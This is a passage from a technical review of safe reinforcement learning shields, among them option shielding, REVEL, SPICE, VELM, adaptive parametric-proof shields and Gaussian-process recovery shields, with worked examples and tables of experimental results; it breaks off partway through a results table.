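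Another way to deal with an inexact critic is to train it to overestimate the probability of failure, as Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) do in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*. They also derive a bound on the failure probability that holds with high probability after each policy update. However, one term in the bound is divided by (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, this multiplies the term by 10,000, so the bound can easily exceed 1, in which case it gives no information about the actual risk.

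### From one option to a whole run

If the critic is exact, the rules are correct and the steps are independent, the guarantee for one-step shields carries over to options, so the shielded policy is at least as likely as the original policy to complete the next option safely. The guarantee holds during training only if the critic is already exact when training begins. Like the one-step guarantee, it does not limit the remaining risk.

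Small risks still add up over a run. If each of ten options is independently safe with probability 0.98, the whole run is safe with probability about 0.82. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) show in *EigenSafe* that this kind of decay is typical. Under a fixed policy and some technical conditions, the probability of having stayed safe eventually shrinks by about the same factor at every step, whatever the starting state.

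The critic's estimate also excludes everything that happens after an option ends. The shield can therefore favour an option that is safe in itself but leads somewhere dangerous, just as a one-step shield can with a single action. SQRL's critic would include the later danger, because it estimates safety beyond the next decision. Option safety is easier to learn because it does not depend on Π, but this independence requires a shorter horizon.

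*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) avoids a fixed end point by using a safety critic to predict at every step whether the agent will stay safe for the next H steps. The paper tests this on a simulated four-legged robot that had to cope with pushes and uneven ground. Longer horizons caught delayed falls better but made the critic harder to train and sometimes too cautious. The paper gives no bound on the critic's error.

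To limit the risk of a whole run, a shield would have to account for risks on the rest of the path and on other branches, as in the work of Heck and colleagues. It would also need to know how wrong its critic can be. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, connect the two. Their agent has a budget for the expected total cost of a run, and the shield uses a learned critic to estimate the lowest cost still achievable. If the initial budget is large enough to cover that estimate, they prove that

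expected discounted cost ≤ initial budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ),

where Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. The bound applies throughout training, although Δ may be large at first. It is also sensitive to small errors. With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.001, the second term is 0.2, so a budget of 0.05 guarantees only a cost of at most 0.25. In practice, nobody knows the largest error of a neural network over all states. Still, the inequality shows what accuracy the critic would need, and option shielding has no comparable result.

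### Tests in a simulated city

Ascari and colleagues tested the method in the city simulator from *LogiCity* (2024), which lets researchers choose the map, the road users and the logical rules. The agent starts at a fixed cell and must reach a fixed goal. It observes its coordinates and whether it is school time, which a virtual coin toss decides at the start of each episode. During school time, pedestrians stand on the shortest route. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, breaks a safety rule or runs out of time.

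The larger map has 43 by 43 cells and eight pedestrians. A military zone, which the agent must never enter, lies between the start and the goal and extends to the edge of the map, so every safe route includes a long detour. The smaller map has 23 by 23 cells and three pedestrians, with the goal 20 cells straight ahead. On this map the car has inertia, so at each step it repeats its previous action with probability 0.3 instead of carrying out the new one.

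The ProbLog program declares an action unsafe if it leads into a neighbouring cell with a pedestrian or into the military zone. The agent has four options, one for each direction, and each drives the car to the next intersection. Ascari and colleagues compared their method, which also uses PPO, with PPO on single actions, with and without the one-step logic shield, and with three versions of PPO on options. One had no safety mechanism, one imposed a fixed penalty for violations, and one used a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty during training to meet a safety constraint. Each method ran for 500,000 steps with ten random seeds.

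The table shows how many fewer violations option shielding had than each baseline. A dash means the paper gives no percentage or the baseline did not solve the task.

| Baseline | Solved the larger map? | Larger map, online critic | Smaller map, pretrained critic | Smaller map, online critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single actions, no shield | no | – | – | – |
| Single actions, one-step logic shield | no | – | 98% | 75% |
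| Options, no safety mechanism | yes | 87% | – | – |
| Options, fixed penalty | no | – | 99% | 79% |
| Options, Lagrangian method | yes | 83% | 99% | 80% |

With a pretrained critic, option shielding had almost no violations on the larger map. It learned to reach the goal on both maps, whether or not the critic was pretrained.

The smaller map gives the clearest evidence that looking further ahead helps, because nearly all methods learned a good route there. The one-step program treats stopping next to a pedestrian as safe, even though the car drives on with probability 0.3. An option that leads towards the pedestrians already has low safety at the previous intersection, so the agent can turn off before inertia becomes a problem.

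On the larger map, the methods that choose single actions never learned to reach the goal, probably because the reward comes only at the end of a route of roughly 100 steps. An agent using options needs far fewer decisions to get there. The one-step shield had few violations on this map, as expected when the sensors are perfect and every action has its intended effect. Much of the danger there comes from the options themselves, which commit the agent to driving on even if there is a pedestrian ahead. An agent that uses options but lets a one-step shield interrupt them would have been a useful additional baseline. It might have solved the larger map safely without a critic, though inertia would still have caused accidents on the smaller one.

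It is hard to get the same effect from reward penalties. Ascari and colleagues tried six penalties between 0.1 and 1 on the larger map, and the agent did not learn the task with any of them. The Lagrangian method learned it, but with about 770 violations in the tuning runs for the chosen settings. Stricter settings reduced that number to about 200, but the agent then no longer reached the goal. If the main experiment had a similar baseline, the online critic's 83 percent reduction would still leave around 130 violations.

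### How accurate is the critic?

Ascari and colleagues conclude that the critic is accurate, but their only evidence is coloured maps of its estimates. These show low safety near the pedestrians and the military zone, but not whether an estimate of 0.98 should be 0.95, a difference that matters over a run of many options. The environments are small enough that it should be possible to compute the exact values from the simulator's transition probabilities and measure the error directly.

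On the smaller map, the car's previous action affects what it does next, but the critic receives only the position and whether it is school time. At the start of an option, the critic's estimate is therefore an average over the directions from which the car may have arrived. How often the car arrives from each direction depends on Π, so the estimate still depends partly on Π.

The critic does at least make decisions faster on the larger map, where 100,000 steps took 104 seconds with a pretrained neural critic, 156 seconds with an online one and 182 seconds with the one-step logic shield. On the smaller map, the online critic was the slowest at 193 seconds, compared with 126 for the one-step shield.

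### Violations before training starts

The best results come from the pretrained critic, so it matters how it learned which options were dangerous. According to the paper's appendices, the violation count covers "the whole run" of 500,000 steps. They do not report how much data the pretraining used or whether the count includes violations from that phase. The count probably excludes them, because the pretrained agents had almost no violations on the larger map, and the critic likely needed data from driving on dangerous roads to learn to avoid them.

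If so, the 98 and 99 percent reductions apply only to learning the task, after the agent has gained its safety experience elsewhere. The online critic is the fairer comparison because its 75 to 87 percent reductions include the violations it learned from.

Pretraining on accidents can be reasonable if they happen in simulation or under supervision. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) train their critic on recorded violations before the agent starts learning the task. They suggest collecting these data under human supervision or reusing data from other tasks. A car that has to learn on public roads would need such data or a critic that is useful before it has seen many accidents.

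Option shielding's logic program can calculate that an action is unsafe before the agent takes it, an advantage that its experiments do not use. Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that an agent that receives only a failure signal has to fail a few times before it can learn. With option shielding, the car could in principle drive up to a pedestrian, record that the next action would have a safety of zero, and stop. Inertia would sometimes keep it from stopping in time, but it would not have to hit a pedestrian every time it learned about one.

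### What the designer still has to supply

In these experiments, the rules were correct and the sensors had no noise. This matters because the critic takes the safety of each step from the program, not from observed accidents. It can learn about inertia, which changes the cells the car passes through. But if the rules omit a danger such as falling rocks, the program will keep rating the road as safe, and the critic will learn that rating even if rocks hit the car repeatedly. SQRL's critic could learn about the rocks because it receives a signal when the agent fails.

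The options must also suit the task. Suppose the car has to park halfway along a street with a pedestrian at the far end. The option of driving to the next intersection is unsafe, so the shield discourages the agent from entering the street, even though the first half is safe. A shorter option would solve the problem, but someone would have to design it. Ascari and colleagues leave learning the options and testing in more realistic driving simulators to future work.

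## REVEL and SPICE: checking safety while the agent explores

Option shielding relies on a learned critic whose error nobody has bounded, while a classical shield needs a model with a finite number of states. REVEL and SPICE, two systems from the University of Texas at Austin, use formal proofs for agents with continuous states and actions, such as a car that can accelerate at any rate within a range. Both repeat the safety calculation while the agent learns.

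In REVEL and SPICE, the neural network only proposes actions, and a symbolic calculation determines whether the agent may carry them out. This design avoids verifying the network itself, which would have to be repeated after every training update. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best tools of the time could not verify a single network from its test problems within half an hour.

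### A monitor and a verified brake

REVEL needs a function P#(s, a) that gives the set of all states that could follow if the agent takes action a in state s. Like a classical shield's model, it needs no probabilities but must include everything the real environment can do. The designer also supplies a simple symbolic policy g, which serves as the backup policy, and an invariant set φ for it. The set φ contains all starting states and no unsafe ones, and an agent that follows g from a state in φ never leaves φ as long as the bounds P# are correct. The neural policy f then acts under this rule:

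h(s) = f(s) if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, and h(s) = g(s) otherwise.

The monitor lets the network act only if every possible next state lies in φ, because g can take over safely from there.

Suppose a car is 10 metres from a wall and moves towards it at 4 metres per second. In each one-second step, the car first covers a distance equal to its current speed. Its speed then changes by an amount a, which the agent chooses between −3 and 3, plus an unpredictable disturbance of up to 0.5 in either direction. The symbolic policy brakes with a = −3 until the car stands still, so the speed falls by at least 2.5 per step. The set φ contains every state from which this policy stops the car before the wall.

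If the network proposes holding the car's speed, the car would be 6 metres from the wall after the step, with a speed of up to 4.5. Full braking could then take 4.5 + 2 = 6.5 metres, so the monitor rejects the proposal and the car brakes fully. If the network proposes a = −0.25, the speed would be at most 4.25 and the car would need at most 4.25 + 1.75 = 6 metres to stop, so the monitor allows this action.

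By the same induction argument as for classical shields, a run that starts in φ is safe forever, however bad the network is. But in their experiments, Anderson and colleagues verified the symbolic policy only for a fixed number of steps from any state in φ. Each network action leaves the run in φ, so the proof stops applying only if the symbolic policy stays in control for more than that number of steps in a row.

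### One round of training

A policy that always brakes is safe but not very useful. A poor symbolic policy also limits the network, because φ includes only states that this policy can handle. REVEL therefore improves g and φ during training. Each round begins by "lifting" the current symbolic policy into the mixed class. A network learns to imitate g, while the monitor and g stay in place. Imperfect imitation may reduce reward, but it does not affect safety, because the proof concerns only g and φ.

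The agent then explores with the mixed policy, and gradient updates improve the network. The mixed policy switches between two controllers and may have no exact gradient, so REVEL uses the gradient for the network alone. The old proof stays valid after every update because g and φ have not changed.

Finally, REVEL projects the improved policy back into the symbolic class by finding a symbolic policy that behaves as much like it as possible. The implementation uses piecewise linear policies, which divide the states into regions and compute the action in each with a linear formula. To find a better policy, the algorithm splits a region in two and fits a new formula to each half by imitating the network.

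The algorithm verifies safety during this fitting. Before each adjustment, it calculates a range for every coefficient such that all formulas within the ranges are provably safe. If the adjustment moves coefficients outside these ranges, the algorithm moves them back in. The proof uses abstract interpretation, which follows a whole box of states through the dynamics at once. The box contains every state the agent can reach, and possibly some it can't. If none of the states in the box are unsafe, the formulas are safe.

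REVEL then computes a new φ for the new symbolic policy, and the next round starts. The new φ must contain all starting states but might not contain the agent's current state, so the switch should happen between episodes.

### How close the symbolic policies come to the best one

Anderson and colleagues also bound the reward that the agent gives up. Let g* be the best safe policy in the symbolic class and N the number of rounds. The expected gap between the average cost of the policies g₁, …, g_N and the cost of g* is

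O(σ√(1/N + ε) + β + Lζ).

Here σ² is the variance of the gradient estimates, ε the projection error, β the sampling bias, L a smoothness constant, and ζ an upper limit on the probability that the symbolic policy has to take over. The network learns nothing from steps where that happens, so a smaller ζ gives a better bound.

This result is weaker than convergence to the best safe policy. More rounds reduce only the term 1/N, so a gap remains unless the errors and the interventions also disappear. The comparison is only with the best piecewise linear policy, and a neural policy might do better. The theorem also assumes the cost is a convex function of the policy, which is unusual in reinforcement learning.

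The proof also bounds a covariance by a constant that does not shrink with ζ, then appears to leave that constant out of the final result. A tighter calculation gives a term proportional to √ζ. If the symbolic policy takes over in 1 percent of steps (ζ = 0.01), the factor is 0.1 instead of 0.01. This weakens the claim about reward but does not affect the safety proof.

### REVEL in ten control tasks

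Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten simulated control tasks. They wrote the bounds on the dynamics by hand from the physics of each task, replacing curved functions such as sines with straight-line upper and lower limits. The policies receive positions, speeds and angles as numbers, so the experiments do not involve images or neural predicates.

The baselines were constrained policy optimization (CPO), deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG) with a penalty for violations, and a version of REVEL that never updates its symbolic policy. The table shows the average number of violations per training run for CPO and DDPG, along with the time REVEL spent on its network and on its symbolic policies.

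| Task | Violations, DDPG | Violations, CPO | REVEL, network training (minutes) | REVEL, symbolic policies (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 4 | 673 | 18 | 1 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 92 | 9,906 | 22 | 2 |
| Driving an underpowered car uphill | 0 | 4 | 32 | 89 |
| Obeying a speed limit in two dimensions, with noise | 107 | 0 | 16 | 425 |
| Steering a robot round an obstacle | 96 | 119 | 73 | 361 |
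| Driving a full loop round an obstacle | 4,956 | 22 | 73 | 265 |

DDPG and CPO each violated the specification in eight of the ten tasks. *Neurosymbolic Approaches to Safe Machine Learning* (Anderson, 2023) relies on the proof that REVEL never violates the specification in any of them. The proof applies to the simulator because the handwritten bounds are meant to include everything the simulator can do.

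REVEL lost little reward by staying safe. It performed about as well as DDPG or better in seven tasks. It also beat a version of itself with a fixed symbolic policy in four tasks, two of them by a wide margin. When following another car, the fixed version braked earliest, while REVEL closed the gap faster and braked later without crashing.

REVEL needed much more computation. In eight of the ten tasks, it spent an average of 87 percent of its training time on the symbolic policies, even though it computed only five new ones per run. The two exceptions had simple safety specifications.

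### SPICE: working backwards through a learned model

Reliable bounds on the dynamics are often unavailable. SPICE, presented in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022), therefore has the agent learn a model of the dynamics from its own experience. The model predicts one step at a time, and SPICE uses it both to check actions and to generate simulated experience for training the policy. In the experiments, SPICE updated the model after every ten real episodes, then trained the policy on 70 simulated ones.

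The check uses weakest preconditions, an idea Edsger Dijkstra developed for proving programs correct. The weakest precondition is the least restrictive condition on a program's input that guarantees a desired property of its output. For example, if a program adds 1 to x, the weakest precondition for a positive output is x > −1. SPICE treats its learned model as the program and the safety of the next few states as the desired property, so the weakest precondition is a condition on the agent's next actions.

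Before each action, SPICE approximates the model near the current state with a linear formula and an error range. It starts with the requirement that every state up to the end of the lookahead is safe. Then it works backwards, replacing each state with the formula that predicts it from the previous state and action, and assuming the worst error in the range each time. The final condition contains only known numbers and the actions still to be chosen.

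The car and the wall show how this works with a lookahead of two steps, supposing that the agent has learned the dynamics perfectly. Let d₁ and d₂ be the distances to the wall after one and two steps, a₀ the next action and e₀ the disturbance. The car starts at 10 metres with a speed of 4, so

d₁ = 10 − 4 = 6,

d₂ = 6 − (4 + a₀ + e₀) = 2 − a₀ − e₀.

The first distance is safe whatever the agent does. The second must not be negative even with the worst disturbance, e₀ = 0.5, so the weakest precondition is a₀ ≤ 1.5.

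If the network proposes a₀ = 3, SPICE replaces it with the nearest action that meets the condition, which is 1.5. In general the condition covers all actions in the lookahead, so SPICE finds a complete safe plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposal, carries out only that action, and plans again at the next step. Finding the plan is a quadratic programming problem, which standard software solves quickly. REVEL would have replaced the same proposal with full braking, so SPICE changes the agent's behaviour less.

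Here SPICE changes the action too little. After accelerating by 1.5, the car is 6 metres from the wall with a speed of at least 5. Even with full braking and the most favourable disturbances, it covers at least 5 metres in the next step and 1.5 in the one after, so it will hit the wall. A lookahead of three steps gives the condition 2a₀ + a₁ ≤ −3.5. Since the second action a₁ cannot be lower than −3, the agent must choose a₀ ≤ −0.25, the same limit that REVEL's monitor imposed.

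The safe area may also not be convex, for instance if a robot can pass an obstacle on either side. SPICE divides such an area into convex regions, preferably overlapping ones, and requires each plan to stay within one region. This restriction keeps the number of region combinations from growing exponentially with the lookahead, but it also makes SPICE reject some safe plans that cross from one region to another.

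### A guarantee for the next few steps

SPICE's safety theorem assumes that the real next state lies within the error range of the model's prediction with probability at least 1 − δ, in every state and for every action. It also assumes that the linear formula and its error range cover all the model's predictions within the lookahead. Under these assumptions, the state after i steps is safe with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁱ. For δ = 0.01, this lower bound is about 0.95 after five steps, the lookahead used in most experiments.

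The theorem does not cover steps beyond the lookahead. A more serious problem is that the agent's own actions can lead it to a state with no safe plan, as happened to the car in the wall example. The full theorem requires that, for some sequence of actions, the shield can find a new safe plan at every step. SPICE may leave that sequence because it picks the action nearest to the network's proposal. If no safe plan exists, SPICE switches to a simple backup controller that cannot always keep the agent safe. Continuing with the previous plan would at least keep the guarantee for that plan's remaining steps.

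REVEL doesn't have this problem, because it allows an action only if a verified policy can take over afterwards. Its guarantee is also worst-case, with no chance of failure if the bounds are correct, and holds from the first step of training. SPICE has no model at the start, so the agent collects its first data with a random policy and no shield. However, SPICE doesn't need handwritten dynamics or an initial safe policy.

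### SPICE's violations during training

Anderson and colleagues tested SPICE on the same ten tasks, again with the state supplied as numbers. They compared it with CPO and with a version of SPICE that replaced the symbolic check with the conservative safety critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues. The table shows violations during training for eight of the tasks. No method had any violations in the other two, which involve a speed limit on a straight road.

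| Task | CPO | Safety critic | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving an underpowered car uphill | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| Avoiding an obstacle beside the route | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| Steering a robot round an obstacle | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
| Driving a full loop round an obstacle | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| Following another car | 684 | 137 | 286 |
| Obeying a speed limit in two dimensions, with noise | 286 | 37 | 31 |
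| Obeying a speed limit in two dimensions, without noise | 103 | 64 | 41 |

The paper reports that SPICE reduced violations by an average of 89 percent compared with CPO and 73 percent compared with the critic. These figures come from a geometric mean of the ratios, so the first two tasks have a large influence. Adding up all violations gives smaller reductions of 66 and 44 percent (own calculation). The critic was safer than SPICE in three tasks. Anderson and colleagues suggest that this is because the linear approximation can be inaccurate and because a five-step lookahead can miss long-term danger, which the critic predicts.

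SPICE's reward was close to CPO's in most tasks and about the same as the reward with the critic. SPICE must solve at least one optimisation problem before each action, but it still ran fast enough to produce the data needed for training. Another model-based method, MPC-RCE, averaged only 162 episodes in two days, so it was left out of the comparison.

Violation counts from the REVEL experiments cannot be compared with those from the SPICE experiments. In the task with the underpowered car, for example, CPO had about four violations per run in the REVEL experiments and 2,374 in the SPICE experiments.

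A longer lookahead did not always make SPICE safer. With a lookahead of one step, it usually did badly because the agent often reached states with no safe action. Violations fell as the lookahead grew in the task with the obstacle beside the route, but in several others, including following another car, they rose again when the lookahead became very long. The model's error range widens with every predicted step, so eventually no plan appears safe and the backup controller has to take over. Five steps worked well in most tasks.

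### When the bounds or the model are wrong

Like the proof for a classical shield, REVEL's proof covers only what the bounds P# allow for. Suppose the car is 6 metres from the wall at a speed of 4.25, which the monitor classifies as safe. If the road is icy and full braking lowers the speed by only 1.5 per step, the car travels 4.25 metres and then 2.75, and hits the wall. The designer can widen the bounds to include ice, but then the car has to brake earlier on dry roads too. REVEL keeps the bounds fixed throughout training, whereas other methods revise their proofs at run time or use statistical models of the dynamics.

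SPICE could learn how a car handles on ice only after the car has driven on it. Its theorem assumes a small error probability in every state, but its data come only from states the agent has visited. This matters most during exploration, because a policy that is still improving keeps visiting new states. For example, a model that has seen only gentle braking may predict emergency braking badly, and the shield depends on that prediction most when the car is close to the wall.

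*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* (Wang and Zhu, 2024) addresses the short lookahead. Its system, VELM, also learns the dynamics, but as explicit equations that may include sines, cosines and products. It then approximates the neural policy with a simple linear controller for each time step and calculates all the states that these controllers could reach during the whole task. If this set contains no unsafe states, the network may act as long as every predicted next state lies within the set. If a predicted state falls outside it, the linear controller takes over. In the wall example, such a check would reject the acceleration by 1.5 because the crash happens within the task.

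VELM's safety theorem has the same form as SPICE's, but it covers the whole task. In ten control tasks, six of which came from the REVEL and SPICE experiments, VELM had 99.7 percent fewer unsafe steps than SPICE. It also intervened less in nine of the ten. When balancing a pole on a cart, it replaced 12 percent of the network's actions, while SPICE replaced 81 percent. Its reward was similar to that of an unconstrained agent except in a model of a molecular network, where it intervened in almost half of all steps. On average, VELM spent about 28 percent of its running time constructing shields and 9 percent learning the model.

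These tasks suit VELM because short equations describe their physics well. VELM sets its error range to the largest prediction error in the data so far, so the range may be too narrow for states the agent has not visited. VELM learns a new model only when a real transition falls outside the predicted range, and that transition could already be an accident. Like SPICE, VELM starts with an unshielded random policy.

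Anderson writes that REVEL and SPICE are both hard to apply to complex environments, and the thesis adds a third system that uses neural safety critics, with weaker guarantees, to handle a wider range of tasks. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, return to verifying the neural controller itself. They save time by reusing earlier verification results as training changes the network, and they train several controllers for different starting states instead of one for all. In five control tasks, they verified the trained controllers over horizons up to ten times as long as earlier methods allowed, though the horizons were still finite.

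## Adaptive and recovery-based shields: updating the guarantee as dynamics are learned

REVEL's proof depends on bounds that stay fixed throughout training, while SPICE learns the dynamics but can lead the agent into a state with no safe plan. Ideally, an agent would start with cautious assumptions, relax them as it gathers data, and keep a guarantee for the whole run. The two main ways to try to achieve this are to have an expert prove safety in advance for every possible value of the unknown quantities, or to use a statistical model to check before each action that a backup policy could still bring the agent to safety.

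### Proving a train safe before knowing its brakes

The first method grew out of justified speculative control, which Fulton and Platzer introduced in 2018. An expert writes differential equations for the physical system and a controller that leaves some choices open, such as "brake, or accelerate if there is enough room". The expert proves that the system stays safe however the agent makes those choices, using differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The controller's conditions become the shield, and a fallback action replaces any action that fails them.

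Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate this with a train that must stop before a certain point on the track. The train may accelerate only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e.

Here x is the train's position, v its speed, A its acceleration, B its braking rate, T the longest time until the next decision, and e the point it must not pass. The first three terms give the train's position after T seconds of acceleration, and the fourth is the distance it then needs to stop. For example, a train moving at 20 metres per second with A = B = 1 and T = 1 needs 20.5 + 220.5 = 241 metres of free track.

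This calculation requires the exact braking rate. If the designer knows only that the brakes deliver at least 0.5, the train needs 461.5 metres, and it will brake far too early if the brakes are good. Feng and colleagues therefore write the guaranteed braking rate as a symbol b, so that the proof covers every value of b and the shield can insert better values while the train is running.

The proof uses an invariant, x + v²/2b ≤ e, which means the train can still stop in time if it brakes at rate b. Braking preserves the invariant, and the shield permits acceleration only if the invariant will still hold at the next decision. The train is therefore safe after any number of decisions, by the same induction as for a classical shield. When the shield learns a higher guaranteed braking rate, the invariant still holds because the stopping distance gets shorter.

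The designer has to prove all of this for each new shield, and also that the controller always permits at least one action. Software can decide automatically whether these properties hold if the unknowns are plain numbers and the equations of motion have polynomial solutions. Other cases may require a human to guide the proof.

### Paying for better estimates

The shield estimates the train's braking rate from noisy measurements of its acceleration. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and one measurement puts the braking rate at 0.9. To keep the chance of overestimating the rate at 10⁻⁷, the shield has to subtract about 5.2 standard deviations, which gives 0.38. This is lower than the existing guarantee of 0.5, so the shield keeps 0.5. But if 25 measurements average 0.9, the shield subtracts only about 0.10 and can guarantee a rate of about 0.80. The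 train then needs just under 300 metres of free track to accelerate, instead of 461.5.

Each update uses up part of a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the designer accepts for the run. With a budget of 10⁻⁶, the shield can make ten updates with an error probability of 10⁻⁷ each. The probability that at least one is wrong is at most the sum, 10⁻⁶. If all are right, the invariant keeps the train safe, so the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − 10⁻⁶. Once the budget is used up, the shield can no longer improve its bounds, but the old ones remain valid, so the guarantee holds however long the run lasts.

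An agent uses up this budget only by learning, whereas it uses up the risk budgets for known environments by taking dangerous actions. A train can therefore make a million decisions with the same total risk as ten, provided it updates its estimates the same number of times.

At least in this example, the amount of data matters more than how the shield divides its budget. Allocating the entire 10⁻⁶ to one update would reduce the deduction only from 0.104 to 0.095. But this depends on the noise distribution. If the designer knows only the standard deviation, Chebyshev's inequality requires a deduction of about 3,200 standard deviations for an error probability of 10⁻⁷, and 25 measurements would be useless.

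The agent can also learn when to update and which measurements to combine, but it must choose without seeing the measured values. Otherwise it could keep only the most favourable measurements, and the error probabilities would no longer be correct. The shield also prevents the agent from reusing a measurement in a later decision cycle, because the first use may influence where the agent goes next and therefore which data it selects.

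These choices matter more when the unknown quantity varies from place to place. In another version of the train problem, the slope of the track is unknown, but the designer knows how quickly its effect can change per metre. Measurements from further back are less informative, so the shield must choose between a few nearby measurements and many distant ones. Small batches worked better on irregular tracks with precise sensors, and large batches worked better on smoother tracks with noisy sensors. In both cases, the learned strategy did about as well as the best fixed one.

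### What adaptation gains

Feng and colleagues compared their shield with an unshielded agent and with a shield that never updates its bounds. In the most complex task, an aircraft must avoid another that may or may not be following the standard avoidance rules. The table shows average rewards after training and, in the last column, the unshielded agent's average number of crashes during training. Neither shielded agent crashed during training or testing.

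| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Reward, fixed shield | Crashes in training, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train crossing a hill repeatedly | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks, precise sensors | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train on smoother tracks, noisy sensors | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot finding a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

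The adaptive shield recovered most of the reward that the fixed shield lost. The robot could not learn its task with the fixed shield, because it was allowed to cross the river only where it knew there was a bridge. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge. The shield increased training time by at most 15 percent.

Zero crashes is the expected result under the theorem, but it is a weak test of the actual crash probability. The safety budget was 10⁻⁷ per episode in all tasks except the first. Three training runs of 10,000 aircraft episodes each without a crash would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the crash probability is below about 10⁻⁴ (own calculation). The stricter 10⁻⁷ bound depends on the proof and its assumptions. The budget also resets each episode in those tasks, so the total risk over 10,000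 episodes could reach 0.001.

### One decision with a Gaussian process

The train's designer knows the form of the equations but not the values of some quantities in them. If nobody can write down such equations, the agent has to learn the dynamics as a whole. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value and how uncertain that prediction is. The uncertainty is small near situations in the training data and grows with distance from them.

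Like REVEL, the method needs a backup policy and an invariant set for that policy. The agent starts inside this set but may leave it, as long as the backup policy can very probably bring the agent back within N steps without an accident. The shield checks this before every action.

Suppose a robot balances a pole that must not tilt more than 12 degrees in either direction. At each step, the backup policy halves the tilt, and disturbances then change it by at most 1.5 degrees. The range from −3 to 3 degrees is an invariant set under the backup policy, since a tilt of 3 becomes at most 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. The pole is now tilted 6 degrees, and the neural policy proposes a movement that would temporarily increase the tilt.

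The Gaussian process predicts that the proposed movement will result in a tilt of 8 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.3. It then predicts what would happen if the backup policy took over from there. Each further step halves the uncertainty from the step before and adds new uncertainty of 0.3. With a permitted error of 10⁻⁴, the shield checks a range of about 3.7 standard deviations on either side of each prediction.

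| Step | Who acts | Predicted tilt | Range checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | neural policy | 8 | 6.9 to 9.1 |
| 2 | backup policy | 4 | 2.8 to 5.2 |
| 3 | backup policy | 2 | 0.7 to 3.3 |
| 4 | backup policy | 1 | −0.3 to 2.3 |

All four ranges lie within the 12-degree limit, and the last lies entirely inside the invariant set, so the shield allows the movement if N is at least 4. The robot carries out only this movement, and the shield then repeats the whole check from the new tilt. With N = 3, the shield would have rejected the movement because the range at the third step extends slightly beyond 3 degrees.

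Now suppose the robot has rarely tried such a movement, so the standard deviation is 1.2, although the prediction is still 8 degrees. The first range extends to about 12.5 degrees, so the shield rejects the movement and the backup policy acts instead. This is safe because the previous check already covered the backup policy taking over at this point. As the agent gathers more data, the ranges narrow and the shield permits more movements.

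### Adding up the risk of many decisions

The train's safety budget is a sum of errors over updates, but the Gaussian process shield's guarantee must include a small risk εₜ for every approved action. With εₜ = 10⁻⁴ over 1,000 steps, these risks add up to 0.1, so the run is safe with probability at least 0.9.

To cover an endless run, the designer can reduce εₜ over time so that the sum stays finite. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest εₜ = ε/((t + 1)²π²). With ε = 0.1, the permitted error falls to about 10⁻⁸ by the thousandth step. The shield must then check 5.6 standard deviations instead of 3.7, so the ranges are only about 1.5 times as wide. However, the figure of 10⁻⁸ is correct only if the predictions follow a normal distribution even in their extreme tails.

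The theorem therefore needs several assumptions besides the backup policy and its invariant set. The dynamics and the backup policy must be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in the input changes the output by at most a constant multiple of that change. The designer must know the limits of the disturbances and the variance of the sensor noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the real outcomes must stay within a certain multiple of the predicted uncertainty. The predicted distributions must also be close enough to normal for their skewness and heavier tails to be negligible. Goodall and Belardinelli report that this last assumption broadly holds in most of their environments.

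The ranges also seem too narrow when the state consists of several numbers. The shield checks an ellipsoid around the prediction but sizes it using the normal distribution of a single number. For εₜ = 10⁻⁵, a state of four numbers would fall outside this ellipsoid with a probability of about 0.0011, over a hundred times εₜ (own calculation). Leaving the ellipsoid doesn't necessarily mean an accident, and the shield's calculation is correct for a single flat boundary. But with several boundaries and several steps, the shield would have to add up the error probabilities.

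Calculating the ranges directly is faster than sampling possible futures. Goodall and Belardinelli estimate that a sampling shield needs about 46,000 samples per check for εₜ = 10⁻⁵ and 99 percent confidence, but the formula they cite gives about 460,000.

### How well the Gaussian process shield works

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on ten tasks, with five training runs each. The table compares it with DMPS, an earlier shield that requires the exact dynamics, and with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which have no shield. Each cell shows the average reward, followed by the probability of a safe episode at the end of training.

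| Task | Gaussian process shield | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole while moving at a set speed | 30.7; 1.00 | 65.1; 1.00 | 152.0; 0.98 | 171.0; 0.81 |
| Driving an underpowered car uphill | 91.3; 1.00 | 81.2; 1.00 | −30.4; 0.995 | 73.2; 0.88 |
| Steering round a badly placed obstacle | 22.9; 1.00 | 20.2; 1.00 | 15.3; 0.94 | 34.2; 0.00 |
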